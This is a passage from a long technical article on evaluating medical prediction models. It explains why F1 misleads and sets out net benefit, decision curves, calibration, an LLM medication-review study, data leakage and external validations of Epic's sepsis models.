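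Rutjes and colleagues say, though, that a case-control study meant to judge how a test performs overall in practice should closely imitate a study of a single group of patients. That means choosing controls with the same symptoms as the cases and including mild cases as well as severe ones.

The choice of cases and controls doesn't always change the result. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, combined studies of a test that detects tuberculosis DNA in spinal tissue. Nine studies together gave a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 100%. Leaving out the four with what the review calls overt control groups gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. If spectrum bias had inflated the sensitivity, leaving those studies out should have lowered it, but it rose slightly.

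This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only five studies remained and the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so a fairly large effect could have gone unnoticed. The review's table of studies also describes the participants in two of the four excluded studies as patients with suspected spinal tuberculosis, so their controls may not have been very different from ordinary patients. Still, there is good reason to expect a small effect for this test, because it detects the bacterium's DNA, which a patient with a different spinal disease doesn't have. The choice of controls matters much more for a model that uses symptoms, voices or amino acids, because it relies on signs that many illnesses share.

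The definition of disease mattered far more in the same review. When studies used only a laboratory culture of the bacterium to decide who had tuberculosis, specificity was 62%. Ye and colleagues think this is mostly because cultures miss real infections, so some of the DNA test's correct positive results are counted as false positives.

A broader survey, *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses* (Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues, 2012), examined 95 meta-analyses covering 976 studies of diagnostic tests. The odds of reporting good accuracy were about three times as high for meta-analyses that mixed study designs as for those that included only clinically relevant groups of patients. The confidence interval was wide (1.16 to 8.11), and meta-analyses of different tests may differ in other ways, but the direction of the result agrees with the review by Lijmer and colleagues.

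Researchers can avoid the bias of a case-control study, while keeping much of its savings, by drawing both groups from a single cohort. From the invented clinic's 10,000 patients, they could take all 100 with the condition and a random 300 of the 9,900 without it. This saves money when the diagnoses are already on file and the new test is the main expense, as with stored blood samples. The controls are a random sample of the clinic's patients without the condition, so sensitivity and specificity are unbiased. But the sample's prevalence is 25%, so PPV and F1 still need the correction for prevalence.

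## Unequal harms, decision thresholds and net benefit

A classifier tested on the right patients at the right prevalence still makes two kinds of error, and they rarely do equal harm. A missed cancer can kill, while a false alarm may lead only to a biopsy. But if the treatment is dangerous, the false alarm may be the worse mistake. To judge a classifier's errors, someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more patient with the condition. Every F1 score has such a number built in that no clinician chose.

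### The exchange rate inside F1

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of patients the model flagged plus the number who have the condition. Suppose a revised model finds one more patient with the condition and raises k more false alarms. The numerator grows by 2 and the denominator by 1 + k, so F1 stays the same only if 2 / (1 + k) equals the old F1. Solving for k gives

k = 2 / F1 − 1

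On the invented test set, where F1 is 0.90, finding one more patient offsets 1.2 more false alarms. In the clinic, where the same classifier has an F1 of 0.15, it offsets 12. The disease and its treatment don't explain the difference, because missing a patient does the same harm in both places. The number of false alarms offset, k, can't fall below 1 because F1 can't exceed 1, so F1 can't represent a decision in which a false alarm is worse than a missed case.

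This exchange rate also determines which cut-off gives the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a model's predicted risks are accurate, F1 is highest when the model flags everyone whose risk is at least half the model's maximum F1. Flagging one more patient with risk p adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half of F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same rule differently and shows that a related measure, half the product of PPV and sensitivity, is highest at a cut-off equal to half the PPV, which doesn't depend on the harm of errors either.

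Many teams choose the cut-off that gives the highest F1, so the model's accuracy determines which patients they treat. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decision theory, in which the cut-off depends only on how harmful each type of error is. Under the F1 rule, whether a patient is flagged also depends on who else is in the group. If a patient with a 10% risk has the highest risk in the group, the rule flags them. If the group is large and everyone else has a 50% risk, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the cut-off is about 33%, so the rule does not flag the same patient.

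### What a decision threshold says about harm

The alternative is to start from the decision. Suppose a doctor is considering a biopsy for a patient whose risk of cancer is p. If the patient has cancer, the biopsy brings a benefit B compared with doing nothing. If not, it does harm H. The expected gain from the biopsy is pB − (1 − p)H. At the decision threshold t, the doctor has no preference either way, so the gain is zero and

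H / B = t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, this ratio is 1/9. A doctor who uses this threshold judges that an unnecessary biopsy does one ninth as much harm as finding a cancer does good, and so accepts up to nine false positives per true positive. A threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19, and a threshold of 50% means accepting up to one. Doctors can also set the threshold by deciding how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. For example, ten biopsies per cancer corresponds to a threshold of 10%.

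Net benefit applies this ratio to a whole group of patients. Acting on every flag produces a total gain of TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by B and by the number of patients N, and replacing H / B with the odds at the threshold, gives

Net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, after subtracting the false positives at their agreed weight. The formula has no separate terms for false negatives and true negatives, but B and H account for them. Van Calster and colleagues explain that B is the difference between treating a patient with the condition and missing them, and H is the difference between treating someone without it and leaving them untreated.

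In the invented clinic, the classifier finds 90 of the 100 patients with the condition and raises 990 false alarms among 10,000 people. At a threshold of 5%, its net benefit is 0.009 − 0.099 × 1/19, or about +0.004. At 10%, it is 0.009 − 0.099 × 1/9, or −0.002. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0, so a doctor with a 10% threshold would do better to flag nobody than to use the classifier, even though its test-set F1 was 0.90.

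| Threshold | False positives accepted per true positive | Classifier | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | +80 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | +70 | −102 |
| 5% | 19 | +38 | −421 |
| 10% | 9 | −20 | −1,000 |
| 20% | 4 | −158 | −2,375 |

The last two columns give net benefit per 10,000 patients. A value of +38 is equivalent to finding 38 patients with the condition and raising no false alarms.

A yes-or-no classifier is useful only if the doctor's treatment threshold is below the PPV and above the risk among unflagged patients. If the threshold is higher, even flagged patients aren't at high enough risk to treat, and if it is lower, the doctor should treat unflagged patients too. The useful range is 0.11% to 8.3% in the clinic and 10% to 90% on the balanced test set. These ranges don't overlap, so no doctor who would benefit from the classifier on the test set would benefit from the same flags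 in the clinic. At a threshold of exactly 10%, the classifier is no better than flagging everybody on the test set and worse than flagging nobody in the clinic.

### Decision curves

Doctors and patients don't all have the same threshold, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of them. Vickers and Elkin introduced this plot, the decision curve, in 2006. The horizontal axis shows the threshold and the vertical axis shows net benefit. Two reference lines show the net benefit without a model, and the one for flagging nobody is flat at zero. The line for flagging everybody starts near the prevalence, falls as the threshold rises, and crosses zero when the threshold equals the prevalence. A model that predicts risks gets its own curve, with its flags recalculated at each threshold. The model is worth considering at any threshold where its curve is above both lines.

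*Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* (Piovani, Sokou and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that predicts whether endometrial cancer will spread within three years of surgery. One oncologist worries most about relapse and would give chemotherapy and radiotherapy at a risk of 5%. Another worries more about side effects and would wait until the risk reached 50%. The model's net benefit is about 0.05 for the first oncologist and 0.005 for the second. Both values are higher than the net benefit of treating every patient or treating none, so the oncologists can agree to use the model even though they disagree about when to treat.

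The reference lines represent real options. Doctors often give antibiotics to everyone with suspected sepsis, and health services often don't offer an unproven screening test to anyone. Assel and Vickers note that for many cancers a test exists but doctors don't use it. F1 can't fairly represent this second option, because flagging nobody scores zero and any classifier that finds a single case scores higher.

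Decision curves can also distinguish models that look alike on other measures. Piovani and colleagues describe a study by Fu and colleagues of three models for predicting brain infections in intensive care patients. No model was clearly best on the usual measures of ranking and calibration, but only one had a positive net benefit over a wide range of thresholds.

### Four tests for one cancer

Assel and Vickers asked whether F1 would at least rank tests correctly. They compared four hypothetical tests for a cancer that 20% of the tested patients have and that becomes incurable if missed. They assumed most clinicians would do 10 to 20 biopsies to find one such cancer, which means a decision threshold between 5% and 10%. The table gives counts for 10,000 patients, 2,000 of whom have cancer.

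| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Biopsies | Cancers found | F1 | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Specific" test | 60% | 90% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.111 |
| "Sensitive" test | 90% | 60% | 5,000 | 1,800 | 0.51 | 0.144 |
| "Highly sensitive" test | 95% | 50% | 5,900 | 1,900 | 0.48 | 0.146 |
| "Extremely sensitive" test | 99% | 47% | 6,220 | 1,980 | 0.48 | 0.151 |
| Biopsy everybody | 100% | 0% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.111 |

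Readers can check the correct ranking without net benefit by counting the extra biopsies needed to find each extra cancer. Moving from the "specific" to the "sensitive" test takes five extra biopsies per extra cancer. Moving from the "sensitive" to the "highly sensitive" test takes nine, since it adds 900 biopsies and finds 100 more cancers. Moving on to the "extremely sensitive" test takes four. The clinicians would accept ten, so each change is worth making. The "extremely sensitive" test is therefore the best, and the "specific" test, which misses 800 cancers, is the worst.

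F1 gives almost the opposite order. Assel and Vickers call it a complete reversal, although the two most sensitive tests are nearly tied at 0.48. At a 10% threshold, the test with the highest F1 is no better than biopsying everyone. At 5% it is worse, with a net benefit of 0.116 against 0.158.

Net benefit had to agree with the clinicians because it is their rule written as a formula. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) admitted in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that clinical judgement is "hardwired" into net benefit. Vickers also helped to invent decision curves and is a co-author of the review by Van Calster and colleagues. None of this affects the case against F1, which depends only on the biopsy counts and the limit of ten. The four tests are invented, so they show that F1 can rank the worst test highest for a realistic decision, but not how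 often this happens in published research.

### Why choosing another β doesn't solve the problem

Because sensitivity matters more here, one could use an Fβ score with a β above 1, but researchers rarely do. When Assel and Vickers searched PubMed, "F1 score" returned 13,531 records, "F2 score" 88 and "F3 score" two.

F2 correctly ranks the "extremely sensitive" test first but still wrongly ranks the "sensitive" test above the "highly sensitive" one. Correcting this takes a β above about 2.4, and a doctor is unlikely to be able to say whether sensitivity matters 2.3 or 2.5 times as much as PPV. F3 ranks all four tests correctly at 20% prevalence, but problems arise when the prevalence changes.

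| Prevalence | Best test by net benefit, 5% threshold | Best test by net benefit, 10% threshold | Best test by F1 | Best test by F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Extremely sensitive | Extremely sensitive | Specific | Extremely sensitive |
| 12.5% | Extremely sensitive | Sensitive | Specific | Extremely sensitive |
| 9% | Extremely sensitive | Specific | Specific | Sensitive |

At 12.5% prevalence, using the "extremely sensitive" test instead of the "sensitive" one means 1,250 more biopsies per 10,000 patients to find about 113 more cancers, or 11 biopsies per extra cancer. A doctor with a 10% threshold accepts at most ten, so should now choose the "sensitive" test. F3 doesn't depend on the doctor's threshold, and it ranks the "extremely sensitive" test higher. At 9% prevalence, F3 narrowly ranks the "sensitive" test higher, although the "extremely sensitive" one is better for a doctor with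 a 5% threshold. F1 ranks the right test higher in only one of the six combinations of prevalence and threshold. In that combination the prevalence is below the threshold, and Assel and Vickers consider it unusual to use a test at all in that situation.

This happens because the exchange rate in Fβ changes with prevalence. Finding one more patient makes up for (1 + β²) / Fβ − 1 more false alarms. With F3, the rate for the "extremely sensitive" test is about 11 at 20% prevalence, 13 at 12.5% and 14 or 15 at 9%. A doctor with a 10% threshold accepts nine false alarms per extra patient found at any prevalence. To make Fβ agree, a researcher would have to know the prevalence where doctors will use the test and adjust β to suit both that prevalence and the test's own results, and with that information they could calculate net benefit directly.

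### Calibration and proper measures

Comparing a patient's predicted risk with a threshold makes sense only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, about 10 of every 100 patients given a 10% risk should have the condition. Researchers usually check this with a calibration plot, which shows observed frequency against predicted risk. Good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration, since halving every predicted risk changes calibration but not AUROC.

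A good measure of a risk model should be proper, meaning that, on average, no set of wrong risks can score better than the true ones. It is strictly proper if only the true risks get the best score. F1 at a fixed clinical threshold is not proper.

Van Calster and colleagues showed this with simulated patients whose true risks they knew. About 30% had the condition, and the threshold was 10%. The true risks had an F1 of 0.50. They then lowered every risk, so that a patient with a true risk of 20% appeared to have a risk of about 8%. F1 rose to 0.56 because the model flagged fewer people, but net benefit fell from 0.231 to 0.210, so anyone choosing by F1 would have picked the wrong set of risks.

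Their review assessed 32 measures on two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should have a clear purpose, meaning that it either describes statistical performance alone or correctly accounts for the harm done by each kind of error. Seventeen measures met both criteria, including AUROC, the calibration measures and net benefit. Fourteen met one criterion, and F1 was the only measure that met neither. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), reports the same counts.

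F1 fails the second criterion because it ignores true negatives, which amounts to a judgement about which patients matter that isn't based on any estimate of harm. That criterion is partly a matter of opinion, but whether a measure is proper is a mathematical question. F1 is improper at most clinical thresholds, as are accuracy, balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation, and sensitivity and specificity on their own. Van Calster and colleagues still allow researchers to report sensitivity and specificity together as a description. They say F1 becomes proper when the threshold equals the prevalence, but by the rule Lipton and colleagues proved, that threshold should be half the best achievable F1, which equals the prevalence only by coincidence.

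### An ovarian tumour model before and after correction

The ovarian tumour model ADNEX shows the same problem in real patients. When Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women, it had an AUROC of 0.91 and, at a 10% threshold, an F1 of 0.82 and a net benefit of 0.44. But it underestimated risk, with 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted.

Logistic recalibration corrected this by fitting a simple formula that converts the old risks into new ones. The formula keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC can't change.

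| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 | Same |
| Observed cancers divided by predicted cancers | 1.23 | 1.00 | Better |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 | Better |
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% | Better |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% | Worse |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.69 | Worse |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 | Worse |
| Matthews correlation | 0.63 | 0.48 | Worse |
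| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | Worse |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 | Slightly better |

Recalibration brought the predicted risks closer to the truth, but most of the summary classification measures got worse, and only the diagnostic odds ratio improved. Because the recalibrated risks were higher, more women crossed the 10% threshold, including 13 more with malignant tumours and 105 more with benign ones. That is about eight extra false positives per extra cancer, just under the nine that a 10% threshold allows, so net benefit rose very slightly. F1 fell because, at an F1 of 0.82, finding one more cancer makes up for only 1.4 false positives.

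Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40% for this decision. Recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients, so the corrected model can still reach an F1 of at least 0.82 at some cut-off. By the half-of-F1 rule, the cut-off that maximizes its F1 must be about 41% or more. A team that tuned the model for F1 would therefore set a threshold higher than any these clinicians gave.

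The highest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, here 0.49, and giving every woman the more extensive surgery would score 0.43. ADNEX's net benefit of 0.44 is better than that simple policy by about 0.014, which is equivalent to roughly 13 fewer unnecessary extensive operations per 100 women with no more cancers missed. In a hospital where only 10% of tumours are malignant, ADNEX's F1 would be only 0.37, as calculated earlier, but its net benefit would be 0.06, compared with zero for operating extensively on everybody or on nobody. Its advantage over the best simple policy would therefore be about four times as large there, even though its F1 would be less than half as high.

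A strictly proper measure can still lead to bad treatment decisions. One such measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Assel and colleagues compared two tests for a dangerous but easily treated condition with a prevalence of 20%. One had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other had these figures reversed. The Brier score was better for the second test, which missed half the cases, because most people didn't have the condition. At a threshold of 5%, net benefit was 0.169 for the first test and 0.098 for the second. The expected score of a strictly proper measure is best when the predicted risks are correct, but a measure used to guide treatment also has to include the harm of each error.

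### Errors that look the same in the table

Net benefit weights all false positives equally and all true positives equally, but errors of the same type can do very different amounts of harm. A correct flag may also come with wrong advice.

Both problems appear in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025). The team gave patient records from the north-west of England to gpt-oss-120b, an open language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. For each patient, the model had to identify any medication problem that needed action and recommend what to do about it. An experienced clinician then reviewed its answers for a sample of 277 patients that the team had selected to include many complicated cases.

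The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found problems (100% sensitivity) and 12 of the 71 without a problem (83.1% specificity), giving an F1 of 0.97. For a more typical population, the team estimated an F1 of 0.948, which few clinical models exceed.

But the model gave a fully correct answer for only 130 patients, or 46.9%. It identified all the problems and nothing else in 121 of the 206 true positives, and recommended the right action in 71 of those 121. The other 135 true positives count as successes in the confusion matrix, although each answer was incomplete or wrong in some way.

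The team found 178 separate failures. Only 25 were factual errors, such as getting the ingredients of a heart drug wrong. The other 153 were failures to apply medical knowledge to the patient's situation:

- In 51 cases the model was too sure of itself, usually recommending a change before gathering information it needed.
- In 49 it applied a guideline without adjusting it to the patient. It advised restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped taking.
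- In 30 it misunderstood how care works in Britain. It called two strengths of ramipril a duplicate prescription, although the patient needed both tablets to make up the dose.
- In 23 it had the right goal but an unsafe way of getting there, such as stopping a contraceptive before arranging another.

A clinician also graded the harm each failure could do if someone followed the advice without checking it. About 48% would have done no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could have done severe harm because it advised stopping the heart drug verapamil immediately without finding out why the patient was taking it. None seemed likely to cause death. These results are fairly reassuring, but Normand and colleagues point out that reviews of long-term medicines may offer fewer chances for serious harm than emergency care.

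The headline figures are probably too high, because only one clinician did the main review and saw the model's answers before forming an opinion. The team estimated the effect by running the model ten times on each patient. Patients the model hadn't flagged at first stayed unflagged only 63% of the time. From such figures, the team calculated that the model would agree with its own first answers about 88% of the time, while the clinician agreed with them 95.7% of the time. The model also had no free-text notes, couldn't look anything up, and was given instructions that pushed it to be decisive. Newer models with access to full records may well make fewer of these mistakes, but F1 on the yes-or-no question would barely rise because it was already close to 1.

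Net benefit calculated from the same yes-or-no counts would not reflect this problem either. A better analysis would give different kinds of error different weights. In the invented clinic, at a 5% threshold, 19 ordinary false alarms cancel out one true positive. If 40 of the 990 false alarms led to complications as bad as finding a case is good, those 40 would cancel out 40 true positives and the other 950 would cancel out 50. That would offset all 90 true positives and leave the classifier with a net benefit of zero.

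### Objections

Some researchers reply that F1 is meant for comparing models, not for measuring clinical value. Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026) argue in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* that F1 separates classifiers better than accuracy or AUROC when positives are rare. They cite a prenatal screening study in which accuracy and AUROC were high although the screening missed many affected pregnancies. They also say that most studies rank models by F1 alone without testing whether the differences could be due to chance, and they provide software for those tests.

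Testing whether a difference in F1 is due to chance is an improvement, but it doesn't show whether F1 favours the right model. F1 ranked the worst of the four cancer tests first, and a larger study would only make that mistake more statistically certain. The one case where F1 is a safe guide is when one model finds more cases than another on the same patients and raises fewer false alarms, because that model has a higher F1 and a higher net benefit at every threshold. When a model makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, the comparison depends on the relative harm of the two errors. Concern about poor sensitivity in a screening test is a good reason to report sensitivity itself.

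Another objection is that thresholds are hard to establish and differ between patients. Assel and Vickers answer that doctors can usually say at what risk they would do a biopsy, and that a doctor who can't has no use for a predicted risk. They offer no survey to support the first claim. The range of 5% to 40% for ovarian surgery is also very wide, from accepting 19 false positives per true positive to accepting 1.5. Van Calster and colleagues agree that the right threshold can vary with the patient, the clinician and the health system.

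F1 doesn't avoid this difficulty. A single F1 score is calculated with one cut-off for everyone, so the same cut-off is used for a young patient who fears cancer and an older one who dreads surgery. With a decision curve, doctors need to agree only on a plausible range of thresholds. ADNEX was better than both reference strategies across the whole range from 5% to 40%, so disagreement within that range didn't matter. In the invented clinic, the classifier helps at 5% and does harm at 10%, so the doctors would have to settle their disagreement before using it.

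Specialists also disagree about net benefit. Some prefer to divide it by the prevalence, so that a perfect model always scores 1 and studies are easier to compare. Decision scientists object that this hides prevalence, which is part of what makes a model useful. Others prefer expected cost, which adds up the errors weighted by their harm. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the clinic's classifier has a cost of 10 × 9 + 990, or 1,080, and flagging nobody has a cost of 100 × 9, or 900. Net benefit at a 10% threshold also ranks flagging nobody above the classifier.

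Net benefit uses the doctor's threshold as the cut-off, while expected cost uses whichever cut-off gave the lowest cost in the data. For ADNEX with a nine-to-one ratio, the lowest-cost cut-off was 6% before recalibration and 15% afterwards. Searching for the best cut-off can make up for badly calibrated risks, but the result then depends on that particular set of patients, and a doctor can no longer compare the displayed risk directly with their own threshold.

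Specialists also disagree about whether to report confidence intervals for net benefit. Opponents argue that a clinic has to do something now, so it should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain the estimate. This makes sense for a doctor choosing between two policies that are already available. But a hospital that could run a larger study before installing a model also needs to know how likely the estimate is to be wrong, because that determines whether the study is worth its cost.

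## Why results on past records may not hold for new patients

Even if a team has tested a model on the right kind of patients, corrected for prevalence and chosen a threshold that its doctors accept, the model can do worse on new patients, because most tests use existing records. These records contain facts that nobody knew when the model would have made its prediction, often omit patients with incomplete data, and come from one period and a few hospitals.

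The clearest evidence comes from models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Many US hospitals use such a model, and outside researchers have repeatedly tested the most common one. They mostly report AUROC, so the F1 scores given here for sepsis models are calculated from each study's sensitivity and PPV.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a sepsis prediction model that gives every inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.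 Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model. They ran it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted an alert whenever the score reached 6.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
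|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's AUROC was 0.63. It alerted on 18% of stays, with a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Its F1 was 0.18, compared with 0.12 for flagging every patient. Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians had already given most of the patients with sepsis timely antibiotics. The model caught only 183 of those who had not received them in time, or 7% of all the sepsis cases.

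Epic disputed the study and objected to its alert threshold, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic also maintained that the model still helped clinicians intervene early. But a higher threshold could not have changed the AUROC, and the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Singh thought the two teams disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

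### Information that does not exist yet

A retrospective test can give a model information that it would not have had at the time of prediction, a problem called data leakage. Suppose a nurse draws a blood sample at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 10:00. If the research database files the result under 8:00, the model can use it two hours earlier in the test than it could on the ward. Diagnosis codes are a worse problem because hospital staff often add them after the patient has gone home. Researchers can prevent leakage by reconstructing each record as it stood at the time of prediction and giving the model only that data.

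*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that remains even when timestamps are correct. If a doctor orders antibiotics at 9:00, a model that runs at 9:15 can legitimately use the order, but the order exists because the doctor already suspects an infection. A model that relies on such signs of suspicion can predict sepsis very well and still be of little use before anyone suspects an infection.

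In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 develop sepsis. Doctors order blood cultures for 85 of those 100 before they meet the formal definition, and for 15 of the other 900. A rule that flags everyone with a blood culture order has a sensitivity of 85%, a PPV of 85% and an F1 of 0.85. The rule uses no information from after sepsis onset, but it flags only patients whom doctors were already investigating.

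Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. The models had no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, yet they performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in the first Epic model, using 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood during severe illness. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then evaluated the model three times, each time with an earlier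 stopping point.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | 0.27 |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.13 |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.08 |

Flagging every patient would have given an F1 of 0.09, so before clinicians acted the model was no better than guessing. A hospital that saw only the first row would have thought it had a good early warning system. Epic had made antibiotics one of the model's inputs, which Kamran and colleagues suggest is part of the explanation.

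The loss of clinicians' clues can't explain the whole fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, though. Records also contain less data early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the definition of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. They also used each patient's highest score. Many patients without sepsis had days to reach a high score, while those with sepsis often had only a few hours, which probably lowered the AUROC further. Still, the Epic model's AUROC fell more than the simple model's, after starting only slightly higher.

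### How to test for borrowed judgement

Yang and colleagues propose starting with the stage of care at which clinicians will use the model. A model that ranks patients who are already under investigation may use every order in the record. If the aim is to warn staff before they suspect anything, the developers have to find out where each important input comes from and whether it would exist at that point. Deleting the orders isn't enough, because a worried nurse also measures blood pressure more often, and even the number of measurements can reveal that staff suspect something.

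Researchers next pick an observable event as a proxy for when clinicians recognised the problem, such as the first note that mentions a suspicion, the first relevant test or the first treatment. They count only predictions made before that event, then repeat the analysis with other events to check whether the choice affects the results. Kamran and colleagues did much the same. No such event shows exactly when a doctor first became concerned, and an unrecorded suspicion can still affect the data.

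A developer may make the bolder claim that its model notices a patient getting worse before the staff do. Yang and colleagues set three tests for this claim, using the example of patients recovering from major surgery on the pancreas, some of whom develop a leak.

1. Reviewers judge whether a patient has departed from normal recovery, using only what was in the record at a given time, such as 6:00 on the third day. They don't know what happened later or what the model predicted, and the set includes patients who recovered without trouble.
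2. The researchers compare the model's output with the reviewers' judgements, including its calibration and the number of false alarms for each day of patient care.
3. They check whether the model's alert came before the event that marks recognition by clinicians.

Suppose the reviewers see no problem in the 6:00 record but see one in the 12:00 record, and a doctor orders a scan at 20:00. An alert at 15:00 counts as recognising the problem five hours before the doctor did. An alert at 4:00 is a forecast, since there was nothing yet to recognise. An alert at 9:00 could be either. The staff must not see the alerts during the tests, because seeing them may change when the staff act.

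Yang and colleagues present an argument but no data. Their full procedure would be expensive because experts have to read the same patient's record at several points in time, so they suggest doing this only for a sample. The simpler check, which cuts off the test at the first order, needs only timestamps that hospitals already store.

### Labels that record something else

Epic trained its first model to predict which patients hospitals had billed for sepsis, and it treated the time a clinician intervened as the start of sepsis. Wong told MedCity News that the model was therefore "essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis". Billing also differs between hospitals and between departments. If nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, the bill might not mention it, and the training data would label that patient as not having sepsis. A test on data labelled the same way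 would count the model as correct when it missed such a patient. Singh's team used clinical criteria instead, which probably explains much of the gap between the AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 and the 0.63 they found.

Clinical criteria have the same fault to a lesser degree. A common definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Researchers usually identify the suspicion from an order for a culture and a course of antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated can't meet the definition. If a model flags a patient whom doctors overlooked entirely, the alert isn't counted as correct, although an early warning system would be most useful for these patients.

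Labels from a single reader can also distort the F1 score. Suppose one doctor reviews the invented clinic's 10,000 patients and correctly labels all 100 who have the condition, but also wrongly labels 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 and appear to miss 198 cases, so its F1 would be 0.50, while a classifier that had learned the doctor's mistakes would have an F1 of 1.00. At a prevalence of 1%, even a careful reader's false positives can outnumber the real cases, which is why researchers use several readers and settle the disagreements.

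### The revised sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients before they switch it on. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting when each system began to use it. All four had adjusted the model locally. The table shows its performance at each system, using the score threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases there.

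| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| F1 at that score | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, so the result held up on new patients. The new version did better than the first at every site, and its performance fell only slightly when the researchers counted only scores from before the first culture, lactate or antibiotic order. Typical warnings came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians recognised sepsis. This is progress on the first model's main weakness.

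F1 was low everywhere because only 2% to 6% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. It was highest in Oregon, which had the most sepsis, although the model was better at Emory and MetroHealth at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

Doctors could see the alerts during the study, and the alerts may have led some of them to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. This would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues point out that recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the switch and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

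A model's measured performance also depends on whether researchers score it per stay or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the revised model was running without local adjustment and staff couldn't see its output. When the researchers scored the model once per stay, its AUROC was 0.86 and its PPV was 14.5%. When they scored every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

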